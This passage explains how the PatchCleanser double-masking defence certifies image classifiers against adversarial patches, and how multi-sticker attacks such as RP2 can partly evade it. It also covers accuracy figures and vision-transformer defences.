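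Now suppose the image shows a Stop sign, and a patch on pixels 5 and 6 makes the classifier predict "speed limit". Only mask B hides the patch, so the prediction is "stop" with B and "speed limit" with A or C. Because the predictions differ, PatchCleanser starts a second round, in which it keeps B in place and adds each of the other masks in turn. The patch stays hidden, so the prediction is "stop" every time. PatchCleanser outputs a minority prediction if every second-round prediction matches it, so here it outputs "stop".

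An attacker cannot exploit this rule to impose a label. Suppose the classifier predicts "speed limit" only under mask A, and "stop" under B and C. In the second round, PatchCleanser keeps A and adds each of the other masks in turn. Adding B hides the patch and changes the prediction to "stop", so PatchCleanser rejects "speed limit" and outputs the majority prediction, "stop".

Both outcomes depend on the classifier recognising the sign when two masks cover parts of it. To certify a test image, PatchCleanser applies every pair of masks to the clean version. If the classifier labels it correctly each time, no patch within the size limit can make the defence give a wrong label for that image. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) defines certified robust accuracy as the share of test images that pass this check. This share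 is a lower bound on accuracy under attack.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) lists PatchCleanser's clean accuracy on ImageNet as 83.9% and its certified accuracy as 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the image, in any position. LaVAN's standard square is just under this size, so the certified figure applies to it whatever its colours. The figure also applies to GDPA's patches, opaque or transparent, if they stay within that size.

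The defence guarantees nothing for the remaining 37.9% of images, although it may still work on many of them. The defender also has to choose the patch size limit in advance. In the ten-pixel example, a patch on pixels 3 to 5 would not fit under any mask. Larger masks would hide it, but they would also hide more of the object, and fewer images would pass.

### Several stickers instead of one patch

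RP2's stickers cover separate parts of a sign, so a mask large enough to hide all of them might also hide most of the sign. Suppose the attacker in the ten-pixel example places one-pixel stickers on pixels 2 and 9. Together they have the same area as the earlier patch, but a single mask would need to be eight pixels wide to cover both. With the original masks, at least one sticker is always visible in the first round. If one sticker is enough to produce "speed limit", all the first answers agree and PatchCleanser outputs the wrong label without starting a second round.

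In practice, hiding one sticker may weaken the others. He and colleagues tested this with digital versions of LaVAN and RP2 on ImageNet, using masks that covered 3%, 6% or 12% of the image. The table gives the range of accuracy with PatchCleanser across the three mask sizes. Without a defence, accuracy never exceeded 6.2%.

| Share of image altered | LaVAN | RP2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86.3–90.6% | 56.4–63.0% |
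| 6% | 82.8–86.7% | 25.8–43.2% |
| 12% | 76.2–81.6% | 16.7–22.2% |

He et al. conclude that RP2 cannot evade PatchCleanser because the masks spoil its pattern, but their figures only partly support this. The defence restored accuracy to about 60% when the stickers altered 3% of the image, but accuracy was only about 20% when they altered 12%. He et al. also found that patches spread widely across an image can defeat certified defences that assume a single bounded region.

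A defender could place two or three masks at once, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. With 36 mask positions, checking every pair of single masks takes 630 runs of the classifier. The same check takes about 198,000 runs for two separate stickers and about 25.5 million for three. No such scheme can defend against RP2's full-size poster, because covering it would leave nothing of the sign to classify.

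Recent defences for vision transformers try to handle several patches without a proof of robustness. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) uses LaVAN to make its test patches, partly because LaVAN can place several in unimportant parts of the image. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) identifies suspicious tokens and applies random transformations to them. On ImageNet with ViT-B/16, it reached 79.2% accuracy under LaVAN and 77.2% under GDPA, and its evaluation also includes RP2 as an attack with several patches per image. Random transformations make a patch harder to optimise, but an attacker who knows about them can average over many random draws, as EOT does for camera angles, so a full test of such a defence has to include this attacker.
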